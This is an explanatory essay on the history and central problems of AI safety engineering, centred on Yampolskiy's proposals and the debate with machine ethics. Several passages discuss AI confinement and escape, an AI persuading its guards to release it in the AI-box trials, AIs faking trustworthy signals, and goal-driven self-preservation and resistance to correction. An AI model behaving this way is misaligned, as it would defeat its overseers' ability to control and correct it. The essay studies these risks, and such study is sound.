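# AI safety engineering: how the field began and how it defines its central problems

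## What the field is called and what came before it

AI safety engineering is the practice of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that they do not cause harm. The name covers two bodies of work with separate origins. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed it in October 2011 for a new field that would deal with machines more intelligent than people. He rejected attempts to let machines make ethical decisions and called for a "science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents" in an abstract for a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki (PT-AI, *Program*, 2011). The other body of work, which is older than the name, applies to AI the methods engineers have long used to keep aircraft, railways and chemical plants from killing people. An international workshop adopted the name in that sense in September 2018. *What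 is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), presented there, addresses programs that learn by trial and error.

One person who works on AI safety engineering may be thinking about a system that can outwit its supervisors, and another about a system that a hospital or carmaker wants to put into service next year. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the wider field of AI safety either. They point out that how the field is defined affects which research gets priority and whom governments treat as experts.

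### The basic concepts

Safety engineers distinguish three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Harm is damage, such as injury or death. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

With a gas boiler in a family house, the harm to avoid is carbon monoxide poisoning, and the hazard is a blocked flue that lets the gas collect indoors. Engineers distinguish hazard from harm because a hazard can exist without hurting anyone, as when the flue is blocked while the family is away. They first identify the hazards by searching the design and the record of past accidents for every way the boiler could become dangerous. Then they analyze the risk, estimating how often flues block, how fast the gas builds up, and how many people sleep in the house. Finally, they manage the risk, and some remedies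 are better than others. A sealed unit that draws its air from outside and vents its exhaust there removes most of the hazard. A sensor that cuts off the fuel limits it. An alarm only warns people, and a yearly inspection works only if someone books it.

No remedy brings the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes conventional safety science as keeping risk within an acceptable threshold under a technology's standard operating conditions. A boiler has such conditions, and it behaves this winter much as it did last winter. According to *Safe AI* (2022), safety engineering developed around systems of this kind, which are deterministic and do not change, and now faces systems that learn and that act in largely unpredictable surroundings. This makes all three steps harder. Nobody can list every dangerous state of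 such a system in advance, past failure rates may not apply to the next version, and a safeguard may fail in a situation that no tester thought of.

The concepts behind Yampolskiy's proposal come from speculation about the future of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human ability or more across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. The best-known definition of superintelligence, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, leaves open how to build it, as *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes. One possible route is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn.

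Readers often confuse machine ethics, which Yampolskiy criticized in 2011, with AI ethics. Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that make moral judgements themselves, while AI ethics studies the moral and social effects of AI as people build and use it. Suppose a hospital buys a robot that brings patients their medicine. Designing the robot to decide for itself what to do when a patient refuses a dose, weighing the patient's freedom against their health, is a problem in machine ethics. AI ethics covers whether the hospital may keep the robot's recordings and whether the robot understands some accents worse than others.

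### Three early warnings

People worried about machines escaping human control before computers existed. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that intelligent machines would eventually replace humans as the dominant form of life. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had Butler in mind in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not explain how this would happen, beyond the machines' superior ability, and he proposed no remedy.

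Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in 1960. It argues that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that the action is over before people have the information to step in. Since people cannot count on correcting the machine midway, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure at the outset that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

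Wang quotes a different line from the same essay, on the approaching "dominance of the machine", and reads Wiener as fearing that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. The sentence about purpose describes a danger that arises even when a machine does exactly what its makers specified, if they specified the wrong thing and cannot stop it. This is the concern that later researchers took up. The online *Timeline of AI safety* records that Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, writing in 2016, credited Wiener with a clear statement of the problem and added that nobody had solved it.

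I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its most influential form in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

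Good's reasoning shows how a loop of improvement could begin, but whether it becomes an explosion depends on the size of the later gains. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain *g*, and each later redesign brings *k* times the gain before it. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed *g*/(1 − *k*). With *k* at one half, for example, the total is limited to twice the first gain. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's definition gives no value for *k*, and much of the later disagreement about self-improving AI is, in effect, about how large it is.

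Under the docility condition, people would learn from the machine how to control it, so its advice would be worth having only if the machine were already trustworthy. Good does not explain in the passage how to make it trustworthy. In 1970, however, he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he called for an association to take up the matter.

The idea of such a loop predates Good. A timeline of early ideas about AI risk by Muehlhauser (2012) includes a passage on machines that build machines more complex than themselves, a process that could "become explosive". This idea goes back to lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. It reached a wider public in 1993, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a coming "singularity" and of the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

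None of the three warnings rested on data or a formal model. Burden et al. class them as speculation, and think the astronomer Martin Rees was reasonable to place Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". In 1950 Turing had conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines, but he defended conjecture as a guide to research. The three warnings seem to have had the same value at the time, as conjectures that lacked convincing arguments but could guide research.

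### Universities and outsiders in the 2000s

By the late 2000s, the questions academics asked about intelligent machines were mostly moral ones. The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop had introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987, calling for a theory and practice in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates machine ethics as a field to a 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, followed in 2008, and its publisher advertised it as the first book on building artificial moral agents. Roboethics, which concerns the duties of the people who design and use robots, developed alongside machine ethics and had its first symposium in Sanremo in 2004. Such work was indeed booming when Yampolskiy complained, in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*,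 that machine ethics and robot rights were "quickly becoming hot topics".

The people who worried about superintelligence mostly worked elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Until 2006, its declared purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI itself. It later turned to warning against unsafe AI that others might build. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the features a benevolent machine would need and how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's.

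The Singularity Institute campaigned as much as it did research. Its newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) lists an advocacy director, a fundraising challenge, donors from the previous two months and openings for volunteers alongside an update on the AI project. The institute's early money came largely from technology entrepreneurs such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and it had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Much of the argument took place on mailing lists and blogs, and academics at the time could easily ignore all of this.

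That was beginning to change. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the subject a base at a university. After the Thessaloniki conference, PT-AI's *Report for "The Reasoner"* noted a "move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity and named Bostrom and Yampolskiy among the speakers involved. Yampolskiy was thus addressing both the outsiders and the academics, and he used the outsiders' concerns to attack machine ethics, the academics' favourite project. In a later interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), he described the goal of machine ethics as an "artificial ethicist" and objected above all to letting one decide who lives and who dies.

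### Who coined "AI safety" and "the control problem"

The term "AI safety" was in use by 2003, so the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) is wrong to credit Yampolskiy with coining it in a 2011 publication. On 11 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, posted a critique of the Singularity Institute to two mailing lists. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values". He used the phrase elsewhere in the message without defining it, so he evidently expected readers to understand it. Earlier uses may well exist, since any English speaker can put the two words together.

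Hibbard's message also shows that "safety" already suggested a comparison with dangerous industries. Yudkowsky doubted that Congress would adopt workable rules or that officials could tell whether a design was safe. Hibbard answered that government workers already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that unsafe AI was certain without similar democratic control.

Safety work on ordinary AI goes back further. In the 1980s, engineers were checking expert systems, which are programs that encode the rules of human specialists. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) recommended to colleagues *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, a book he and Subrata Das had published in July 2000 that combined software engineering with AI planning.

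The narrower claim that Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" as the name of a distinct field in 2011 is better supported. That is the year of his talk, which he gave on 4 October, rather than of its publication. The PT-AI conference organisers date the printed volume to September 2012, with a copyright year of 2013.

"AI safety" became the usual name some years later, and Yampolskiy's paper may have had little to do with it. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, dates the change to around 2015. According to the essay, people who feared human extinction chose the phrase because it also covered respectable problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one insider's view of other people's motives, but the date fits with the 2016 publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the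 essay cites as an example.

The broad name then caused problems for the people who had chosen it. Some of them began to say "existential safety" when they meant extinction. Others preferred "alignment", the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or humanity intend or value. A 2021 thesis called "alignment" the more popular term and the one more specific to extinction. Usage has since reversed, and the essay, by the same author, reports a researcher who does "alignment" and wants nothing to do with "that crazy safety stuff". Political attacks on "AI safety" in the United States have also pushed some organisations towards "AI security". The British institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in 2025.

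No single person coined "the control problem" either. Engineers have long used the phrase for the routine task of finding inputs that bring a system to a desired state. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) starts from Wiener's cybernetics and from the contrast with older technologies, whose behaviour people could specify and predict. In AI safety, the phrase means keeping an AI more capable than its makers from acting against their interests. Good's remark about docility already contained this idea, and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin discussed the same difficulty in a 1979 book by Pamela McCorduck. The phrase was in use as a title by 26 October 2011, three weeks after Yampolskiy's talk, when an Oxford student society heard a lecture that the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists as "Superintelligence: The Control Problem". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*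 popularised the phrase.

### Chronology

- **1951:** Alan Turing predicts that thinking machines will at some stage take control.
- **1965:** I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues found the Singularity Institute.
- **2011:** Roman Yampolskiy proposes AI safety engineering as a field.
- **2016:** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears.
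- **2018:** The First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering meets.
- **2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **About 2026:** Some researchers say that they work on alignment and not on safety.

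## The proposal to engineer safe machines instead of ethical ones

In the eight-page paper behind the Thessaloniki talk, Yampolskiy proposes that engineers isolate a powerful machine, ask it only harmless questions and require a proof of safety from each new version, instead of trying to make it ethical. He also wants to restrict AGI research and deny robots any rights. Most of the paper concerns the "control problem", though the phrase does not appear in it. Yampolskiy (2015) reprinted the paper as a chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* and changed its title to "Superintelligence Safety Engineering", which describes the subject better.

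Yampolskiy's proposal is milder than his original title, which calls machine ethics "a wrong approach". He wants scientific work on safe machines to supplement the philosophers' discussion, and he expects his safety engineers to keep up with the latest work in machine ethics. He complains that most published papers only repeat that machines need ethics and then argue about which ethics they should have, with proposals already including Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish ethics.

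### Two arguments against moral machines

Yampolskiy argues that because people disagree about ethics, nobody could ever choose one ethical code for machines "to the satisfaction of humanity as a whole". People do disagree about ethics, but no set of rules could meet that standard, including the laws he wants machines to obey.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had answered this objection in *Scientific American*'s "Robot Be Good" (2010), a year before he raised it. They point out that machines usually work in narrow domains, where most ethicists agree about particular cases even when they disagree about theory. Where ethicists disagree about cases, the Andersons would not let the machine act on its own. This is a good answer for a robot that hands out pills, although even when ethicists agree, patients may not agree with them. It is weaker for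 a machine meant to do anything a person can, because such a machine will run into all the cases on which people differ.

Yampolskiy also argues that even if machine ethics succeeded, the machines would sometimes behave badly. Colin Allen and two colleagues had proposed a Moral Turing Test in 2000, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its moral answers from a person's. Yampolskiy credits the test's inventors with the point that people sometimes behave badly, so a machine that matched them would too, and nobody should accept that from something they designed. This is an objection to copying people, which the Andersons did not want to do. In *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), Susan Anderson complains that AI researchers are biased towards reproducing human thinking and human values, when "we can do better". Wallach, in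 *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), likewise thought that machines free of human prejudices and fears might turn out more moral than people. The argument is stronger against systems that learn from whatever human-produced data is available. Michael Anderson doubted in the 2021 interview that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from such systems.

It is also unclear whom Yampolskiy was attacking. He writes that nobody needs machines that are "Full Ethical Agents", a term from the philosopher James Moor's scale, which Anderson and Anderson set out in *Machine Ethics* (2011). An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to behave well, such as a cash machine that does not cheat the customer. An explicit ethical agent works out the best action from ethical principles, much as a chess program works out a move. Only a full ethical agent has the consciousness, intentions and free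 will that people have, or think they have. The Andersons were trying to build explicit agents and said so. Yampolskiy's objection therefore applies to a more ambitious project than theirs, though his later remarks suggest that he objected to any machine that passes moral judgement on people.

He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", and supported the "law abiding" part with a long quotation from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson argues that while robots are about as capable as people, people should want partners who settle disputes by a shared law, and need not care much about the robots' other values. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees choosing a country, who have few skills to offer and mostly care whether the locals respect their property. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves,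 people could prosper for a long time.

One of Hanson's commenters asked why engineers who can make a machine value obedience to the law should not give it other values as well. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* raises a second doubt, about power. It starts from the calculation that a creature able to take people's property gains by doing so whenever the property, less the cost of seizing it, is worth more than anything the owners would go on to produce. On that reasoning, the law protects people only while AI is roughly as weak as they are. The piece later moves partway towards Hanson's view, because robots seem less able to selectively break a law they need for their own dealings, but this depends on their being unable to write an exception for humans.

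### Confinement and the safe question

Several thinkers had proposed confining dangerous AI before 2011. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested in 1986 that people could confine such machines and study their output, Bostrom had proposed an "oracle" that only answers questions, and the philosopher David Chalmers had recommended keeping AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they behave. Yampolskiy recast the idea as a problem in computer security. His AI confinement problem is the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without the confinement authority's permission. An AI that breaks the confinement protocol has "escaped", even if its hardware has not moved.

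A sealed machine is useful only if people can ask it questions, but every answer lets information out. Yampolskiy proposes asking only "safe questions", meaning those a human could answer without the machine's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that look equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first.

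Suppose that exactly one of them works. A scientist who guesses has an even chance of finishing in 3 years and an even chance of needing 6, which comes to 4.5 years on average. A true answer from the AI brings the time down to 3 years, and a false one pushes it up to 6. If the AI tells the truth with probability *q*, the expected time in years is

3*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 3*q*,

so asking beats guessing whenever *q* is above one half. Whatever *q* is, the scientist ends up with the cure. A lie costs time and nothing else.

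Yampolskiy adds that the AI's answer fits into a single bit, which makes it hard to hide a message there. He also believes that asking the AI can only speed up progress, but a lying AI delays the scientist by a year and a half compared with tossing a coin.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that he does not state. One of the two candidates must work. After the first has failed, the scientist must still have the money and patience for three more years of work, because a laboratory that gives up after one failure will never find the cure if the AI lied. The tests must distinguish a cure from a failure, and neither candidate may do lasting damage in testing, or a hostile AI could recommend the more harmful one. People must have found both candidates themselves. The delay must also be tolerable. For a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a lie leads to 150,000 more deaths on average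 than a guess, and 300,000 more than the truth.

These assumptions become harder to satisfy as the question becomes more useful. If one of ten candidates works, finding it by guessing takes 16.5 years on average. With a perfect ranking from the AI, it still takes 3 years. With the worst possible ranking it takes 30, and few laboratories would persist that long. A full ranking of ten items also requires about 22 bits instead of one, which leaves more room for a hidden message. Safe questions also exclude, by definition, any question that only a superintelligence could answer, and those answers are the main reason anyone would want one.

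Yampolskiy proposes that a panel of trained AI safety engineers review each question in advance. The engineers would know the machine's design and its confinement, and might need training in "computer psychology", a profession that he admits does not exist. He thinks the most helpful existing discipline is artimetrics, his own research field, which deals with identifying and authenticating AI agents, robots and avatars.

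### The grand challenge

Confinement applies to machines that do not change. For machines that redesign themselves, Yampolskiy sets the new field the grand challenge of developing safety mechanisms that still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference. He wants to prevent a safe machine from designing a more capable but unsafe successor. Ideally, every generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check.

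Engineers usually settle for a low failure rate, but he asks for proofs because even small risks add up over many redesigns. Suppose each redesign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the safety mechanism, independently of the others. The mechanism then has about a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of surviving 1,000 generations, and a chance below 1 percent of surviving 5,000. For a 99 percent chance of surviving 1,000 generations, the risk per redesign could be only about 1 in 100,000. Testers would need an enormous number of trials to establish a risk that low, and they would have to start again with each new machine.

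Yampolskiy acknowledges that some people think the challenge has no solution, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. He also reports the objections that errors multiply as systems grow more complex, that a single bug would void every guarantee, and that a short circuit could introduce a bug into a perfect design. He leaves these objections unanswered, and his later paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

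Yampolskiy also leaves open what the proof should establish. A proof checker can confirm that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory. But someone has to state the property first, and Yampolskiy does not formally define "safe".

### Limits on research and no rights for robots

Yampolskiy also argues for restricting AGI research, which he compares with human cloning and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, all of which governments already restrict. He does not object to programs that sort mail or check spelling. But he argues that a true AGI could solve any kind of problem and improve itself, so it could outcompete people at everything and make them unnecessary "and so subject to extinction". It might also be conscious, in which case experiments could make it suffer. He proposes that boards of AI experts, like those that vet medical research,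 decide whether a project might lead to AGI. Such projects would lose funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for work on safety and control.

Yampolskiy presents this as a matter of logic, but the step from unnecessary to extinct also requires the premise that the machines would have both a motive and an opportunity to get rid of people. Two pages earlier, he quotes with approval a passage from Hanson that describes people living long and well among robots vastly more capable than themselves. The boards would also face a practical difficulty, because they would have to tell in advance which projects lead to general intelligence, and general-purpose language models now check spelling among many other tasks.

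The same part of the paper contains a better argument, which does not depend on machines being hostile. Yampolskiy takes it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. In this argument, people hand over more and more decisions to machines because machines decide better than people do. Society becomes too complex for people to run, and eventually switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People never decide to surrender control, and no single step looks like a mistake. Yampolskiy concludes that a machine should never be in a position to end a human life or to make any other non-trivial moral judgement about people.

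He rejects robot rights outright, arguing that machines should be inferior by design and expendable. He writes that they cannot feel pain, or at least that engineers can design them not to. He also argues that rights for machines would lead to voting rights, and because software is easy to copy, machine voters would soon outnumber human ones.

The claim about pain does not fit well with his attack on AGI research, where he gave an AGI's possible suffering as a reason to forbid the experiments. If engineers can reliably build machines that feel nothing, that reason disappears. If they cannot, the case against rights loses one of its two arguments. The argument about votes is stronger because it holds whether or not machines feel anything, but it applies only to political rights. Many countries legally protect animals from cruelty without giving them the vote.

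Yampolskiy closes by urging practising computer scientists to take the subject over from theoreticians. He also calls for peer-reviewed journals and conferences on AI safety, which did not yet exist. The paper ends with a quotation in which Samuel Butler demands the destruction of every machine.

### The interview with Luke Muehlhauser

After the paper appeared, Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked Yampolskiy how machine ethics differs from AI safety engineering. Yampolskiy answered that safety engineering treats an AI system as a product, so the only concern is product liability, and the test is whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. He gave the example of a fully autonomous military drone, which has to decide which people are enemies worth killing. The kind he prefers may find targets by itself but leaves the decision to fire to a person. He admitted that real cases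 are less clear-cut. He feared that if machines were given moral authority, people could never take it back or punish a wrong decision, and would end up with "an immortal dictator".

The comparison with product liability supports the proposal less than intended. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even when every unit matches the specification. Wiener's warning that the purpose put into a machine may not be the one we want also applies to specifications.

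Muehlhauser thought the two approaches were complementary. He said constraints might be enough for limited AIs, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need goals that match what people want. Yampolskiy granted that safety engineering works only for AIs that are not fully autonomous, and said that fully autonomous machines "can never be safe and so should not be constructed".

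He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can program them into a machine. He also argued that even with a fixed set of values, nobody could verify that a self-modifying intelligence greater than ours would keep to them, and the best available proof would be probabilistic. A truly intelligent machine, in his view, might come to regard its friendliness as a bias and remove it, as some people raised to serve God lose their faith.

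Muehlhauser, a former Christian, replied that rationality is relative to an agent's goals. A machine that valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to call that value irrational, and people who change their deepest goals are not built like theoretical rational agents. He conceded that even such agents would change their ultimate goals in some cases, and that nobody could yet identify those cases in advance. Yampolskiy's analogy with religion is therefore weak, but a machine might still abandon its original values, as he feared.

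Yampolskiy granted in the interview that fully autonomous machines can never be safe, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. A system that redesigns itself for thousands of generations without human interference is about as autonomous as a machine can be. If such machines can never be safe, his new field cannot meet its own grand challenge. Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning option, and Yampolskiy said he saw no permanent, completely safe one, and that confinement and safety engineering would at best delay the trouble.

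He had also become less supportive of prohibition. He said that stopping the construction of autonomous machines was conceivable but would require restrictions on technology like those of the Amish or North Korea, which he considered neither practical nor desirable. As hardware grew cheaper, the first AGI might be built in someone's garage, where a review board that controls research grants would have no power. His remaining hope for restraint was that researchers who understood the danger would slow down voluntarily.

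### Machines that already face moral choices

The machine ethicists' best reply is that machines already make choices with moral weight, so a designer who leaves ethics out has also made a moral choice. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, call existing autonomous software "ethically blind", meaning that no moral reasoning goes into its decisions, even though they can have moral consequences.

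Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, had already argued that product safety would not be enough. An autonomous system that does harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but people are still hurt. To minimize harm, the system has to consider the harmful consequences of its actions and choose accordingly. Their example is a driverless train that may have to "decide" in a fraction of a second where to steer when there are people on both tracks. Yampolskiy's remedy for the drone, having a person make the final decision, would be too slow for the train.

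They also give an engineering reason. Hundreds of people in different companies build the parts of a modern system, and often none of them can foresee how the whole will respond to something new. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* calls a machine operationally moral as long as its designers can predict every situation it will meet and build in the right response. Once they cannot, the machine needs functional morality, the ability to weigh moral considerations for itself.

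Designers can easily make moral decisions without noticing, even when they build a simple robot. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox and lectures her on the drug's importance. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video indicates that the woman knows. Someone had decided how much her independence and privacy were worth. Susan Anderson later concluded that every interaction between a machine and a person has ethical features, because some of the available actions are always better than others.

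The Andersons had built a small working alternative. Their method takes three duties from medical ethics: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. In their program for advising health workers, each possible action receives a score for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction). They gave the program cases in which the right answer was clear, and it used inductive logic to derive a general rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. For example, if a confused patient refuses a treatment, the worker should accept the refusal if doing so causes no harm (0) and forgoes a small benefit (−1), but should challenge it if accepting it causes even slight harm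 (−1).

The Andersons then put a similar principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how long it would take for the harm to develop or the benefit to be lost. The robot recalculates its duties as time passes, reminds the patient when its principle calls for it, and emails the doctor when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

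Yampolskiy could accept this robot because it follows a fixed specification, people chose the training cases and supply the numbers, it finished learning before it was used with patients, and a person takes over in serious cases. He might call it a well-designed alarm. In such narrow domains, advocates of safe machines and advocates of ethical ones differ mostly in vocabulary.

The Andersons were also closer to his view on life-and-death decisions than his attack suggests. They long held that machines should not act autonomously when lives are at stake, because people disagree too much about such decisions. By 2021 Susan Anderson had made an exception for driverless cars. She argued that everyone agrees on causing the least harm, and that such cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. She still thought that people should set the rules for fatal situations by public vote and take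 responsibility for the results.

The main disagreement is about machines that will meet situations their designers could not foresee. Wallach thinks either engineers must build moral decision-making into such machines or everyone must stop developing them. Yampolskiy would choose to stop, but he does not expect the world to listen. If development will continue anyway, the case for giving the machines at least some moral sensitivity looks strong. According to Allen's summary in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), a chief aim of *Moral Machines* was to start a discussion of whether a partial moral capacity would be better than none. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen wrote that he would need a much more detailed account of the risks before he agreed that nobody should even try to build one.

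Allen and his colleagues had supplied part of such an account themselves. In 2006 they promised industry that a capacity for moral decisions would let it use machines in settings that might otherwise seem too risky. This wider use is dangerous if the capacity is only partial. A hospital that would never leave an ethically blind robot alone with patients might do so with one advertised by its maker as ethical, and the patients could be worse off. The outcome depends on how reliable the robot is and how much people overestimate it, but neither side offered measurements of these.

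### Values inside the word "safe"

Yampolskiy hoped to avoid the disputes of moral philosophy by calling for safe machines instead of ethical ones. That works only if engineers can define "safe" without taking sides in those disputes.

Engineers appear to avoid ethical judgements when they make a gas boiler safe, because everybody agrees that carbon monoxide poisoning is harm. They are still making a value judgement, and the reminder robot requires more disputed ones. Its engineers have to decide whether lecturing a competent adult is harmful, whether having a relative watch is harmful, and how many missed doses would justify either. If their specification mentions only bodily injury, they have decided that privacy does not matter. Making the robot do less is not necessarily safer, since a patient may die without a reminder.

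Yampolskiy's other requirement, that machines be law abiding, can do some of this work. Legislatures and courts exist to settle disagreements about values, and people have more reason to accept their decisions than a programmer's. *Law-Following AI*, a recent defence of designing AI agents to obey human laws, revives the idea, though only as a first step. But laws differ between countries, as moral codes do, and many of their terms require judgement to apply. In an exchange with Allen, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy wrote that no general criteria determine whether an act was negligent, but that people who understand the concept can tell from case to case, which is why American law leaves the question to juries. A machine that had to avoid negligence would need the kind of judgement that Yampolskiy wanted machines to do without.

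A more modest version of Yampolskiy's proposal can survive this objection. People would make the value judgements in advance, write them into the specification and take responsibility for them, and the machine would have no authority to revise them. It would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, and Moor considers designing such agents part of good software engineering. This division of labour is sensible where designers can foresee the situations the machine will face. It gives no guidance for the machines that worried Yampolskiy most, which would be cleverer than their designers and would face situations that nobody had thought of. His 2012 revision of the paper, written with Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute, no longer tried to keep values out. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value".

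## The view that the central problem is controlling a superintelligence

Within about a year of the Thessaloniki talk, Yampolskiy gave up hope that laws could restrain a superintelligence. His 2012 revision with Joshua Fox keeps the name "AI Safety Engineering" and the grand challenge, but they argue that a machine cleverer than people could get round any human rule, so the AI itself "must want to cooperate". On this view, the field's central problem is to give the machine the right goals before it becomes too powerful to correct.

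### How the founding proposal changed

The two papers share many passages, so the differences are easy to find.

| Question | 2011 paper | 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What should machines be like? | "Inherently safe and law abiding" | "Inherently stable and safe", preferably with a mathematical proof |
| Would a shared law protect people, as Hanson thinks? | Yes, even from far more capable robots | Perhaps from robots of roughly human ability, but not from a superintelligence |
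| What must survive self-improvement? | Any safety mechanism that works | Safe goals, because rules will fail |
| Which research is unethical? | All AGI research, perhaps excepting safety work | AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" |
| What is the main danger? | Machines dominate people or make them unnecessary | Machines use up the resources people need to live |
| May machines make serious moral judgements about people? | Never | Only if people are confident that they would endorse those judgements |
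| Should machines have rights? | No | No, unless they have the features that give humans moral status |

In the revision, Yampolskiy and Fox split the long quotation from Hanson in two, accept the half about robots of roughly human ability, and call the other half "incorrect". People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and want the benefits of cooperation. An AI far more powerful than the state could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and it would need nothing that people could offer. Yampolskiy and Fox also consider letting weak early AIs prove their good intentions by showing their source code, but warn that this could do more harm than good if a machine learned to fake such signals faster than it learned to give ones people can check.

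On this view, confinement, which was the first paper's main example of work in the new field, is a "stopgap". One reason is that people have to guard the machine, and it may persuade them to release it. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, describes five trials in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person by text chat to release him. He succeeded in three. Five trials with one player are weak evidence of how often a guard would give in, but they show that someone of ordinary human intelligence can sometimes persuade a guard.

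The change to the rule on research has the largest practical consequences. Under the 2011 rule, every company now trying to build AGI is acting unethically. The 2012 rule lets a company argue that its safety design is careful enough, and the only test it provides for that claim is the judgement of a review board.

### From goals to disaster

The argument behind the revision has four premises, which several writers worked out between 2008 and 2012:

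1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a capable agent reasons to acquire resources, keep running and protect its goals from change.
3. Human values are complex, so designers who try to specify them will probably leave something out.
4. A superintelligence would be too powerful for people to stop or correct.

Therefore, even a small error in a superintelligence's goals could be disastrous.

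In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can use that skill to cure diseases or to calculate the digits of pi forever. The thesis could hold even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp them.

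Bostrom says his thesis concerns only what is possible. It refutes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must also be good, but it does not establish how likely a real machine is to be bad. Yampolskiy and Fox go further, observing that goals favouring human welfare are "a tiny part of the space of possible goals". But designers try to pick good goals rather than picking at random, so the small proportion of good goals matters less, and the claim that failure is likely has to rest on the third premise.

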